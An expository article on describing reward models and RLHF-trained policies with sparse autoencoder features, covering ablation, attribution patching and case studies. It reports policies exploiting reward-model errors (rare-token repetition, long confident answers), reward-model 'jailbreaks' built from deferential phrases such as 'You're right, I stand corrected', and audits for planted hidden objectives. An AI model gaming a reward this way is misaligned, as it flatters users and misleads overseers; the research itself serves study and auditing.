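# Describing reward models and trained policies with sparse autoencoder features

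## Reward models, trained policies and sparse features

A reward model, which some authors call a preference model, is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. Developers of language models train it on human comparisons, then use its scores to train a second model, the policy, which is the model people talk to. The reward model returns only a score and the policy returns only behaviour, so anyone who wants to know whether training favoured accuracy, length or flattery needs another way to find out. Some researchers have tried sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, most of which can be described in a short phrase. The questions are how these features can help describe what a reward model rewards and what a trained policy aims at, and what evidence would show that the descriptions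 are correct.

### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair contains one prompt and two responses, and an annotator, either a person or another language model, marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers collect comparisons instead of grades because comparing responses is often easier and more reliable than scoring them, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes.

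The reward model is usually a converted language model. At every layer, a language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations, and it uses the last layer's list to predict the next token. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard conversion, in which the developer attaches a scalar head, a single layer of weights that combines the activations at the response's last token into one score. In a model with 4,096 activations per token, the score is a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers. Anyone can inspect how the sum is calculated, but the activations have no labels for what they represent.

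To fit the weights, developers borrow a statistical model of contests, the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns every item a hidden positive strength, and the probability that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score *r* turns this into a function of a difference. For a prompt *x*:

$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \frac{e^{r_{\text{chosen}}}}{e^{r_{\text{chosen}}}+e^{r_{\text{rejected}}}} = \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

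The training loss for a pair is minus the logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the model scores both responses equally, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by two points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13. The gradient is proportional to one minus the probability, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly affect the weights most.

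The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, even if that amount varies from prompt to prompt. A score of 3 on a cooking question and a score of −2 on a legal one therefore do not mean that the cooking answer is better. What the reward model learned from its training pairs is reflected in the score differences between answers to the same prompt. A feature that responds to the prompt's topic can shift both scores equally without affecting any comparison. A researcher who correlates features with raw scores across many prompts may well pick up this feature and mistake it for a learned preference for cooking.

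### From a score to a policy

Once the reward model exists, the policy writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Developers hold the policy near its starting point with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has drifted from another. The policy π then maximises

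$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where π_ref is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert derives the best possible policy under this objective:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here *Z(x)* makes the probabilities sum to one and cancels any constant that the reward model adds to every response to a prompt. Even the ideal policy therefore depends on both the reward and the starting model's probabilities. With β equal to 1, a reward five points higher than a rival's multiplies a response's odds against that rival by about 148. If the starting model made the response a million times less probable than the rival, the trained policy still makes it about 6,700 times less probable, so it will rarely produce the response despite the higher reward.

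Real training departs further from the formula. The algorithm learns only from responses the policy happens to sample, so a strong preference in the reward model has no effect if no sampled response triggers it. Training can also over-optimize, so that the score keeps rising while the quality of the responses peaks and then declines. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that help nobody, and the repetition of rare tokens that raise the score through some accident of the reward model's training. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple illustration of the gap between feedback and learning, in which human raters mark the word "precious" as positive but the activations of a model trained on those ratings represent it as negative. Some policies are trained without a separate reward model. Direct preference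 optimization, for example, trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, so the policy's own activations are the only ones available to examine.

### Why single neurons may mix concepts

A neuron is a single unit in a network, and its activity is one number. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs, which is the standard reason for not describing a network by its neurons alone (Anthropic, 2023). In one image model, a single neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a language-model neuron that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition. A network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across several neurons,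 and each neuron takes part in several patterns. Interference between patterns stays tolerable because most concepts are absent from most texts.

Researchers challenged that explanation in the autumn of 2026. Cammarata, who had helped establish it, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread the canonical examples. He estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately) in one language model have one main role. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also found one dominant role for most neurons in another model, though they grant that some are truly polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what a neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it, and found two unrelated concepts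 at once in about 1% or less of sampled cases.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Clean neurons alone would therefore not make a description short. Still, the claim that one must untangle a network before reading it is weaker now than it was in 2023. Sparse autoencoders became a common tool for studying reward models and trained policies while that claim prevailed.

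### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A sparse autoencoder takes the activations at one place in a model, a vector **z** of *d* numbers, and rewrites them in two steps. The encoder produces a much longer vector **h** of *m* numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the original from it:

$$\mathbf{h} = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{z}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

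ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of **h** belongs to one column of the decoder matrix, which is a direction in activation space. That direction, together with the strength at which it is active on a given input, is a feature, and the full set of *m* features is the dictionary. The encoder and decoder weights come from minimising

$$\|\mathbf{z}-\hat{\mathbf{z}}\|_2^2 + \alpha\|\mathbf{h}\|_1$$

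The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second adds up the feature strengths and pushes most of them to zero, which makes the autoencoder sparse. Shu and colleagues explain that without this term, the network could reproduce its input without separating out any features. Raising α leaves fewer features active on each input but makes the reconstruction worse.

The penalty also shrinks features that should be strong. The TopK variant avoids this by dropping the penalty and instead keeping the *K* largest entries of **h** and setting the rest to zero. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) used this variant on Llama-3 models in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, with sixteen times as many features as activations and *K* equal to 3/64 of the number of activations. For a model with 4,096 activations, that gives 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once. They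 trained the autoencoder only on the last token of each sentence, reasoning that a reward depends more on the whole response than on any single word.

Two properties of the method also apply to everything built on it. First, the basic loss measures how accurately the features reconstruct the activations and does not include the score. A direction that strongly affects the reward but accounts for little of the activity can therefore be left in the remainder, the part of **z** that the features fail to reproduce. Second, a dictionary is specific to the model and layer whose activations it was trained on, so a feature in a reward model's dictionary has no automatic counterpart in the policy's.

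### How features get their labels

A trained dictionary is a table of unlabelled directions, too many for people to read one by one. Researchers commonly run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which a feature is most active, and ask a language model what they have in common. Zhang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o on a benchmark of preference pairs. One feature received the label "Calculations and programming". They print three passages for it, two of which end in a boxed final answer to a mathematical problem, while the third praises a piece of code for being reusable. The label covers all three, but it is broad, and a reader who saw only the two mathematical passages might have chosen "final answers" instead. Researchers can also label a feature without using input text, by listing the output words that its direction most favours. Shu and colleagues report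 recent findings that these labels are more promising than input-based ones for explaining what a model writes.

Researchers can also grade a label. Marks and colleagues describe a procedure from earlier work on neurons. GPT-4 first writes an explanation of a neuron from a sample of its activations, scaled from 0 to 10. It then predicts, token by token, how active the neuron would be if the explanation were true. The grade is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. A high grade means that the label accurately describes when the feature is active, but it doesn't show how the feature affects a score. There is also some dispute about how reliable labels are in general.

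### Data, reward model, policy

A sentence such as "apologies are favoured" can be about three different things, and the evidence for each is different.

A claim about apologies can describe the preference data, the reward model or the trained policy. The claim about the data is that annotators chose the response with an apology more often than the one without. A researcher can test this without a reward model by passing both responses through a language model with a dictionary and computing a contrastive score, which measures how much more active a feature is on chosen responses than on rejected ones. The claim about the reward model is that an apology raises the reward. This may be false even if the claim about the data is true, perhaps because the apologetic responses were also longer and the reward model learned to score length. The claim about the policy is that it apologises more after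 training than before. This may be false even if the claim about the reward model is true, for instance because the starting model almost never apologised and training had nothing to reinforce.

A reward model can also give high scores to outputs that no annotator preferred, such as the strings of rare tokens in Lambert's example. Those scores came from an error in the reward model, and the policy learned to exploit it. Inferring a policy's aims from its behaviour takes a further step, because several aims can produce the same behaviour on the training prompts but different behaviour on other prompts.

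### Checks, from weak to strong

The simplest check is whether a feature is more active on responses that score well. Zhang and colleagues sort their labelled features into positive and negative ones by whether their activity correlates with human preference. But a test that passes one useless feature in a hundred will pass about 650 in a dictionary of 65,536, and a language model will write a plausible label for many of them. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare this problem to a brain-imaging study that found regions predictive of social emotion in a dead fish because the analysis had not corrected for the number of comparisons. They report that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

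Testing predictions on new data removes most of the features that matched the reward model's choices by chance. The researcher fixes the list of features first, then tests whether it predicts the reward model's choices on pairs that weren't used to make the list. Researchers can test labels in a similar way. Tigges and colleagues gave a judge model only the written description of a neuron, and the judge could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Testing on new data doesn't rule out confounding, however. If apologies and length were correlated in the old data, they probably are in the new data too.

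Distinguishing features that affect the score from those that only correlate with it requires intervention. Ablation sets a feature to zero inside the model and measures how the score changes, while editing changes the feature's strength or its weight in the score. Ablating every feature in turn takes a lot of compute, so gradient-based methods such as attribution patching are used to estimate the effects. Shu and colleagues describe work in which features tracked parts of speech or syntactic depth, but intervening on them often left the model's predictions unchanged. If ablating a feature does change the score, its direction matters to that model's score, but the feature's label can still be wrong. Ablations also need a control, because Méloux and colleagues include causal analyses among the methods that can mislead on random networks.

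All of these checks begin with a feature that a researcher chose to examine, and a researcher who already knows the answer tends to choose well. In the hardest test, one team trains a planted objective, a goal or behaviour chosen in advance, into a model, and an investigator who doesn't know the objective tries to find it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models in this way. An investigator who succeeds using features should be compared with one who has every other tool but not the features, because a planted objective may be easy to find by talking to the model. Ablation is still needed, because a feature that accompanies the objective without causing any of the behaviour can still lead an investigator to it.

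## How a score is traced to features

When a reward model scores response A above response B, a researcher with a dictionary for that model can ask how much each feature contributed to the difference. If the score is a weighted sum of feature strengths, each feature's contribution is its weight times the difference in its strength between the two responses. Invented examples with such scores can be used to test other methods, because the correct contributions are known.

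### A score as a weighted sum

With a linear head, the score is

$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

where *z_i* is the strength of feature *i* on the response and *w_i* is its weight. Zhang and colleagues built a reward model in exactly this form. In an ordinary reward model the head acts on activations instead, but the autoencoder approximates those activations as a sum of feature directions **d**_i, each multiplied by its strength. If **w**_r is the head's list of weights, then feature *i* has the weight **w**_r · **d**_i (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results). Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, which describes a software library for examining reward models, points out that computing these weights does not require running the model on any text.

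Take an invented reward model with three features.

| Feature | Weight | Strength in A (chosen) | Strength in B (rejected) | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite closing | +0.8 | 2 | 0 | +1.6 |
| Web address | −1.2 | 0 | 1 | +1.2 |
| Correct answer | +0.5 | 1 | 3 | −1.0 |
| Score | | 2.1 | 0.3 | +1.8 |

Each feature contributes its weight times the difference in its strength between responses A and B. A leads by 1.8 because it closes politely and contains no web address. B's answer is more correct, which reduces A's lead by 1.0.

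Once the dictionary exists, this calculation takes one run of the model per response. Training the dictionary takes much more computation. Nadaf puts the training time for one layer of an 8-billion-parameter reward model at 8 to 24 hours on a single A100 graphics processor. The sum shows how the head computes a score from the features, but not which words in the response activated a feature.

### The unexplained remainder

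The feature contributions usually don't add up to the full score unless the head acts on the features themselves. Suppose response A scores 2.6 and response B scores 0.4, and the features account for 2.1 and 0.3 of those scores. This leaves 0.5 of A's score and 0.1 of B's unexplained, so the features account for 1.8 of the 2.2 gap and miss 0.4, or 18%. The gap is more useful to check than the individual scores because the training loss depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt. If the features had missed 0.5 on both responses, they would have explained the gap completely. In a closer pair, an unexplained 0.4 could determine which response scores higher, and the feature contributions would then be the wrong explanation.

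The remainder comes from the autoencoder's reconstruction error, **ε**. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) found that this error held 1–15% of the variance in a small language model's activations. They kept it as a separate term in their analysis to measure its effect alongside the features'. The missing reward cannot be inferred from this share of variance, but with a linear head a researcher can compute the error's contribution to the score, **w**_r · **ε**, for every response. *IR$^3$* (2026), which presents the feature contributions as a "scorecard" for auditing a reward, describes training the autoencoder to preserve reward-relevant information as well as to reconstruct activations. That should shrink the remainder, though it does not guarantee that the features stay easy to label.

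### Comparing chosen and rejected responses

A cheaper approach ignores the weights and looks for features that are stronger in chosen responses. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, define a contrastive score for each feature:

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

Here *h_i⁺* is the feature's total strength on the chosen responses and *h_i⁻* is its total on the rejected ones. Shi and colleagues sum the strengths at the last token of every sentence in the dataset. *C* is the mean of *h⁺* + *h⁻* over all features. Without it, a feature active only once, in a chosen response, would get the maximum score of 1. Adding *C* pulls the scores of such rare features towards zero.

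If the invented pair is the whole dataset, the three features have totals of 2, 1 and 4, so *C* is 7/3, or about 2.33. The contrastive scores are:

- polite closing: 2 / 4.33 = +0.46
- web address: −1 / 3.33 = −0.30
- correct answer: −2 / 6.33 = −0.32

The reward model gives correctness a positive weight, even though correctness has the lowest score of the three features and so looks like the one the model penalizes most. Response B lost despite its correct answer because it also contained a web address and had no polite closing. More data will not fix the misleading score if accurate responses tend to include links to their sources.

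A feature's activation can also differ between two responses without affecting the reward. For example, a fourth feature for exclamation marks might have strength 2 in A, 0 in B and a weight of zero. Its activations match those of polite closing, so the two features get the same contrastive score, even though exclamation marks have no effect on the reward.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a general version of this argument. Their simplest example has two internal numbers that are always equal, and an output that copies the second. A regression of the output on the first number gives a slope of 1, but changing the first number alone does not affect the output. They prove that activations and outputs recorded on ordinary text do not, in general, determine the effect of an intervention. An intervention can push activations in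 a direction in which they never vary on ordinary text, and the recorded data contain no information about the effect of doing so.

Guo and colleagues also tested how much this matters in four language models, using the probability of a correct answer as the output. When ablating a single feature had any effect, regressions on activations predicted the sign of that effect correctly in 17–35% of cases, while predictions from gradients did so in 91–97%. The comparison puts the regressions at some disadvantage because they used only a feature's strength at the final token. They often predicted no effect for features that were active earlier in the text, and each such prediction counted as a miss. But the contrastive score has a similar limitation, since it also depends on which tokens are included in the totals. It is also sensitive to length, because a longer response has more sentence endings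 at which a feature's strength can add to its total. If annotators tended to choose long responses, many features will have positive scores for that reason alone.

The contrastive score needs one run per response and no gradients. It is a reasonable way to describe preference data or shortlist features for ablation.

### Ablating a feature

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) sets out the steps of an ablation that leaves the rest of the layer's activations unchanged:

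1. Run the model up to the layer that the dictionary covers, and encode the activations into features.
2. Set the selected features to zero.
3. Decode the result, and add back the original reconstruction error.
4. Put these activations into the model and run the remaining layers.

Step 3 adds back the error so that its contribution to the score isn't attributed to the ablated feature. In the example, ablating polite closing lowers A's real score from 2.6 to 1.0, a drop of 1.6, which is the feature's weight times its strength. A researcher who forgot to add back the error would get a score of 0.5 and attribute a drop of 2.1 to polite closing, although 0.5 of that drop came from omitting the error.

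Ablation also corrects the misleading contrastive score. Removing the "correct answer" feature from both responses lowers A's score from 2.6 to 2.1 and B's from 0.4 to −1.1. A's lead grows from 2.2 to 3.2, so the feature had helped B more than A. With a linear head, ablation gives the same result as the weighted sum. It adds information for features in earlier layers, where the rest of the model can combine, amplify or discard them. The two methods can disagree badly there, as Nadaf found for the attention and feedforward blocks of two real reward models.

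*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) defines a feature's effect by replacing its strength with an average over many prompts instead of zero. If polite closing has an average strength of 0.5, this replacement lowers A by 1.2 and raises B by 0.4. The gap still shrinks by 1.6, but only because the head is linear. In a deeper layer, the choice of replacement value can change the result. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zero and the mean as different doses of the same intervention, some of which take activations outside the range that the model normally produces. A large effect may then reflect the model's response to unusual activations more than the feature's usual role.

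Part of any effect may also come from disturbing the model, regardless of which features are changed. To control for this, *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* compares each selected set of features with random sets of the same size that are about as active. Ablating the selected features together lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder type, by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, and the random sets did not account for the drop.

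Editing a response can change its score differently from ablating a feature. Deleting "Kind regards", for example, also changes the response's length, its punctuation and probably several other features, so the score may move by a different amount or even in the other direction. Editing the text is a useful separate test because it checks the label as well as the feature.

Measuring each feature's effect by setting it to zero takes one run per feature per response. Setting an inactive feature to zero has no effect, so the researcher can skip most of the dictionary. In the 65,536-feature dictionary described earlier, at most 192 features are active on any one token. But Nadaf needed about 30 minutes to intervene on 64 model components for one preference pair. At that pace, 192 features would take an hour and a half, and a long response would take longer because different features are active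 at each token.

### When features are redundant

Suppose that one feature responds to "https" and another to ".com", and that later layers penalize whichever is stronger:

$$r = -2\max(z_1, z_2)$$

On a response where both features have strength 1, the reward is −2. Ablating either feature alone leaves the reward unchanged, because the other still has strength 1, but ablating both raises it by 2. A researcher who tested features one at a time would wrongly conclude that the reward model has no penalty for web addresses.

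Ablating features one at a time can also overstate their combined effect. If the reward is 2 min(*z₁*, *z₂*) and both strengths are 1, removing either feature lowers the reward by 2. These two effects add up to 4, but removing both features lowers the reward by only 2.

Redundancy seems to be common. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, found in a preliminary check that ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour already known to depend on it. The study therefore used steering, which adds or subtracts a feature's direction and measures what changes. Steering can show what a feature is able to do even if other features do the same thing, so it does not show how much the feature contributed to a particular score.

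Some of the redundancy comes from the autoencoder. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) found it concentrated among the most dominant features. In standard ReLU autoencoders, about 26% of the top ten features belonged to redundant pairs. One cause is what the paper calls sharding. For example, an autoencoder may learn several narrow colour features instead of a general one, each active only when some unrelated context, such as gendered language, is also present. Shards that are active on different texts cause a milder problem than the two web-address features. Ablating one shard has its full effect on the texts where it is active, but if colour is split into four equal shards, each appears a quarter as important as colour when averaged over a dataset.

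Other redundancy is in the model itself, so a better autoencoder would not remove it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* reviews work on self-repair, including a case in which backup attention heads take over when researchers disable the heads that normally perform the task.

Researchers usually handle redundant features by ablating them in groups, but the number of possible groups grows quickly. The 192 features active on one token form 18,336 pairs. Researchers have to choose groups in advance, for example by looking for similar labels or directions, and can miss a redundant feature whose label is different. Redundancy is less of a problem in a linear head, because copies of a feature split its contribution and adding their terms recovers the total.

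### Estimating ablations from gradients

Attribution patching replaces thousands of ablations with one calculation. The model scores the response as usual, and a backward pass, the same operation that computes gradients in training, gives the slope of the score with respect to every feature at once. Multiplying the slope by the change in the feature's strength estimates the effect of the ablation:

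$$\widehat{\Delta r}_i = (0 - z_i)\,\frac{\partial r}{\partial z_i}$$

For polite closing in response A, the slope is 0.8 and the strength falls from 2 to 0, so the estimate is −1.6. This is exact because the score in this example is linear in the feature's strength. When the score isn't linear, the slope at the feature's current strength may be misleading. Suppose a polite closing adds 1.6 to the score once its strength reaches 1, and any further increase in strength adds nothing. At a strength of 2 the slope is zero, so attribution patching gives an effect of zero, but ablating the feature lowers the score by 1.6.

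Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope over several strengths between zero and the current one:

$$\widehat{\Delta r}_i = (0 - z_i)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left.\frac{\partial r}{\partial z_i}\right|_{\text{strength } (k/K)\,z_i}$$

With *K* = 10, the researcher measures the slope at strengths 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1.8. The slope is 1.6 at the first five and zero at the other five, so the average is 0.8 and the estimate is −1.6, which is correct. Both *Sparse Feature Circuits* and *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) use ten steps. This takes roughly ten times as much computation, but the amount still does not depend on the number of features in a layer.

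Researchers avoid ten runs per feature by changing all the features of a layer together, but this has a side effect when features are redundant. In the web-address penalty example, suppose the two features have strengths of 1 and 0.9. Ablating the first feature alone raises the reward from −2 to −1.8, an effect of +0.2. When both are scaled down together, the first stays stronger throughout, so integrated gradients assign it +2 and the second feature nothing. The total of +2 is the correct effect of removing both, but the individual values are shares of that joint effect and can differ a lot from the effects of ablating each feature alone.

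Gradient-based estimates of sparse features' effects appear fairly accurate. *Sparse Feature Circuits* compares estimates with real ablations on 30 inputs to a 70-million-parameter model, and finds attribution patching generally accurate except in the earliest layers, where it underestimates effects. Integrated gradients largely correct this. Guo and colleagues found that gradients also predict the effects of steering well for small changes, and usually get the sign right for changes as large as a feature's highest observed strength. At five times that strength, most predictions were off by more than half.

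Dupre la Tour and Mossing reported that gradient estimates also pick out better features than differences in activation do. They compared pairs of completions to the same prompt, one with an unwanted behaviour and one without, and ranked features by the difference in estimated effect between the two. Their dictionary had about two million features, too many to ablate individually. In both of their case studies, the top 100 features by this ranking included more that could steer a model towards or away from the behaviour than the top 100 by activation difference did. This is only indirect evidence against the contrastive score, because they measured activation differences between two models rather than between chosen and rejected responses.

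### Finding and correcting bad estimates

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identify two reasons why attribution patching misses important components: a flat slope, as in the politeness example, and cancellation. For example, if a component raises the score by 2.0 directly and lowers it by 1.8 through later layers, its true effect is +0.2. If attribution patching overestimates the reduction by 10%, the estimated total falls to +0.02 and the component drops far down the ranking.

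Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to curvature in the layers after the component. For one feature, the leading error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,z_i^2\,\frac{\partial^2 r}{\partial z_i^2}$$

They divide the size of this term by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score. A value near 0 means the estimate is probably sound, while a value near 1 means even its sign may be wrong. Computing the term takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass. On models with 8 billion parameters or more, they estimate that integrated gradients takes about 25 GPU-days per task, and a five-step version of their correction cut the error by up to 82%. They did not measure the extra curvature that an autoencoder's encoder introduces, so these figures may not apply to features.

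Kramár and colleagues recommend using attribution patching as a filter. The researcher ranks every component by its estimated effect, then runs real interventions on the highest-ranked ones. This removes false positives with little computation, but it misses any component whose effect was wrongly estimated as low. To check for such omissions, Kramár and colleagues intervene on random subsets of the remaining components, which puts a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be.

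Exact measurements of some components can also be used to correct the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors in estimates for a single prompt tend to have the same sign. They measured a small sample of components exactly, took the median error, and added it to all the unmeasured estimates. This cut the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. A component's errors also recur from prompt to prompt, and corrections learned on earlier prompts reduced the error in average effects on a factual-recall task by 75–79%. These tests covered neurons and attention heads. They measured components one at a time, so the corrected estimate for either of two redundant features would still be close to zero.

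## What features show inside existing reward models

Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder on a finished reward model without changing the model. In an early attempt, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) found influential features by attribution patching and ablation, then tested whether the feature labels predicted the scores of responses they wrote themselves. Researchers later checked features by retraining reward models on altered data, or by suppressing features to correct preferences that a small edit had reversed.

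### Phrases that raise or lower a score

Riggs and Brinkmann studied an open reward model based on GPT-J, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. Its developers had trained it on Anthropic's HH dataset, about 160,000 human comparisons of an assistant's responses. Brinkmann trained autoencoders on six layers (2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20), with about 32,000 features each. To find the features with the largest effects, Riggs and Brinkmann used the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps between the chosen and rejected responses. They estimated every feature's effect on these pairs with attribution patching, using four steps of integrated gradients, then ablated the top 300 features one at a time.

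One feature in layer 12 is active on "know" in "I don't know". In one pair of responses, ablating it raised the chosen response's score from 4.79 to 6.02, so the phrase had lowered the score of the response that annotators preferred. The rejected response's score didn't change because the feature wasn't active there. The 1.2-point increase is large for this model, since the average gap between chosen and rejected responses in its training data was 1.36 points.

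Other influential features also responded to short, recognisable pieces of text.

| Text that activates the features | Effect on the score | What happened after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Lowers it | The score rose, but part of the penalty remained |
| Repeated text | Lowers it | Ablating two features closed most of the gap |
| Web addresses | Lowers it | The gap remained, even after ablating the top five features |
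| "Thank you", then "No problem!" | Raises it | Ablating four features usually left part of the bonus |
| "You're right", "I stand corrected" | Raises it | Ablating three features left part of the bonus |

Riggs and Brinkmann tested these labels on responses they wrote themselves. "I don't know" scored −7.19 where it was the intended answer, lower than a joke or the irrelevant statement that Paris is the capital of France. Made-up web addresses also scored lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score, as did telling the user that they were right and the assistant was wrong. This apology raised scores on questions about Mark Twain, whales and planets as well as the original question about Paris. They then combined such phrases in responses designed to score highly, which they called jailbreaks of the reward model.

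Riggs and Brinkmann's most careful test was of repetition. One feature accounted for much of the penalty for repetition, and they used attribution patching to find a second, which was active on punctuation after repeated text. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.14, where 1 means the same direction, so features with related roles needn't point the same way. They averaged the effect of ablation over five questions with four paraphrases each. Scores rose most for exact repeats, rose slightly for paraphrases, and did not change for the baseline responses, as expected if the label "repeated text" is right.

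Ablating features usually explained only part of a score gap. The model may have redundant features, as it clearly does for web addresses, or some of the effect may come from the part of the activations that the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct. Earlier layers may also have copied the information to other tokens before the ablation. In these cases, a feature's label can be right even though its measured effect is too small. Part of the gap may also have had another cause, since Riggs and Brinkmann noticed that punctuation alone raised the scores of some of their test responses.

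Features active on film titles and famous names had large estimated effects, but when Riggs used their labels to write responses, the scores didn't change as expected. Riggs later suspected that these features belonged to a larger group for items in a list. If so, the labels described typical examples of the text that activates the features, but not what those examples had in common.

### Readers' objections

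One reader asked whether the features were necessary, since anyone can read high-scoring responses, notice that many contain "thank you", add the phrase to another response and see whether its score rises. The reader noted that developers already work this way and have found strong spurious preferences, such as one for long answers. Riggs had not compared the two approaches and did not expect the current version of the method to do well at finding spurious features across a large dataset without a hypothesis. Riggs argued that features would still help isolate an effect, because they show what else an edit to the text changes.

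Sparse features are not required for finding or reducing a reward model's biases, though they may reveal biases that other methods miss. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates written explanations for 50 response pairs from one reward model, filters them using counterfactual responses, and groups the rest into six likely biases. Fine-tuning on data designed to counter such biases improved three reward models on two tests of bias. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) suppressed ordinary neurons whose activity correlated with biases chosen in advance, such as a preference for length. This made reward models less sensitive to those biases while editing under 2% of all neurons.

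A second objection concerned the test responses. The commenter nostalgebraist counted phrases in the HH training data and found that "https://" appeared only in the rejected response in 940 pairs and only in the chosen response in 199. The counts for "I don't know" were 230 and 165. If the phrase were the only difference between the two responses, the penalty that minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss would be ln(940/199), or about 1.6 points, for a web address and ln(230/165), or about 0.3 points, for "I don't know". A reward model trained on this dataset could therefore reasonably learn to penalize web addresses. The 1.2-point effect of the "I don't know" feature looks too large by this measure, but it comes from one response, and Riggs and Brinkmann had selected the feature for its large effects.

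The counts also include many pairs where penalizing the phrase gives the wrong answer, and nostalgebraist asked what the reward model does with them. It might rank them wrongly, other features might outweigh the penalty, or the feature might be inactive because it depends on more than the phrase. The invented responses could not settle this. They were often unlike anything an assistant in the dataset would write, so they may show only that the reward model handles strange text badly. Riggs thought this likely explained the politeness example, since, as far as Riggs knew, the assistants in the dataset never wrote that exchange.

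Another reader found the features very superficial and asked whether the autoencoder was at fault or the reward model was really this crude. Riggs mainly blamed the reward model, because the HH labels are inconsistent, GPT-J is weak by later standards, and the reward model separated chosen from rejected responses poorly. Riggs would have been surprised to find the same problems in a reward model for ChatGPT. Riggs also reported many features that looked like what a developer would want, such as staying on topic and correct grammar, but the post contains little about them.

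### Safety features checked by retraining

Shi and colleagues looked directly for desirable features in reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, which they trained on about 102,000 preference pairs concerning safety. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on activations from three-quarters of the way through the models. After ranking the features by contrastive score, they asked GPT-4o to rate the top ones from 1 (unrelated to safety) to 5 (strongly related). They kept 32 features rated 5, including ones labelled data privacy, disrespectful language and refusal to provide illegal guidance.

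To check GPT-4o's ratings, human annotators rated 500 randomly sampled features on the same scale. GPT-4o and the annotators gave identical ratings to over 80% of the features and never differed by more than two points. GPT-4o can therefore judge fairly well whether the text that activates a feature is about safety. However, the rating does not distinguish safe from unsafe text, because an insult and a refusal to insult someone can both get a 5.

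GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, but the feature's contrastive score is +0.59, which means it was more active on the responses that annotators chose. The feature may respond to harmful subjects, which safe responses often mention while declining to help. That explanation is more likely than the one the label suggests, which is that annotators preferred harmful content.

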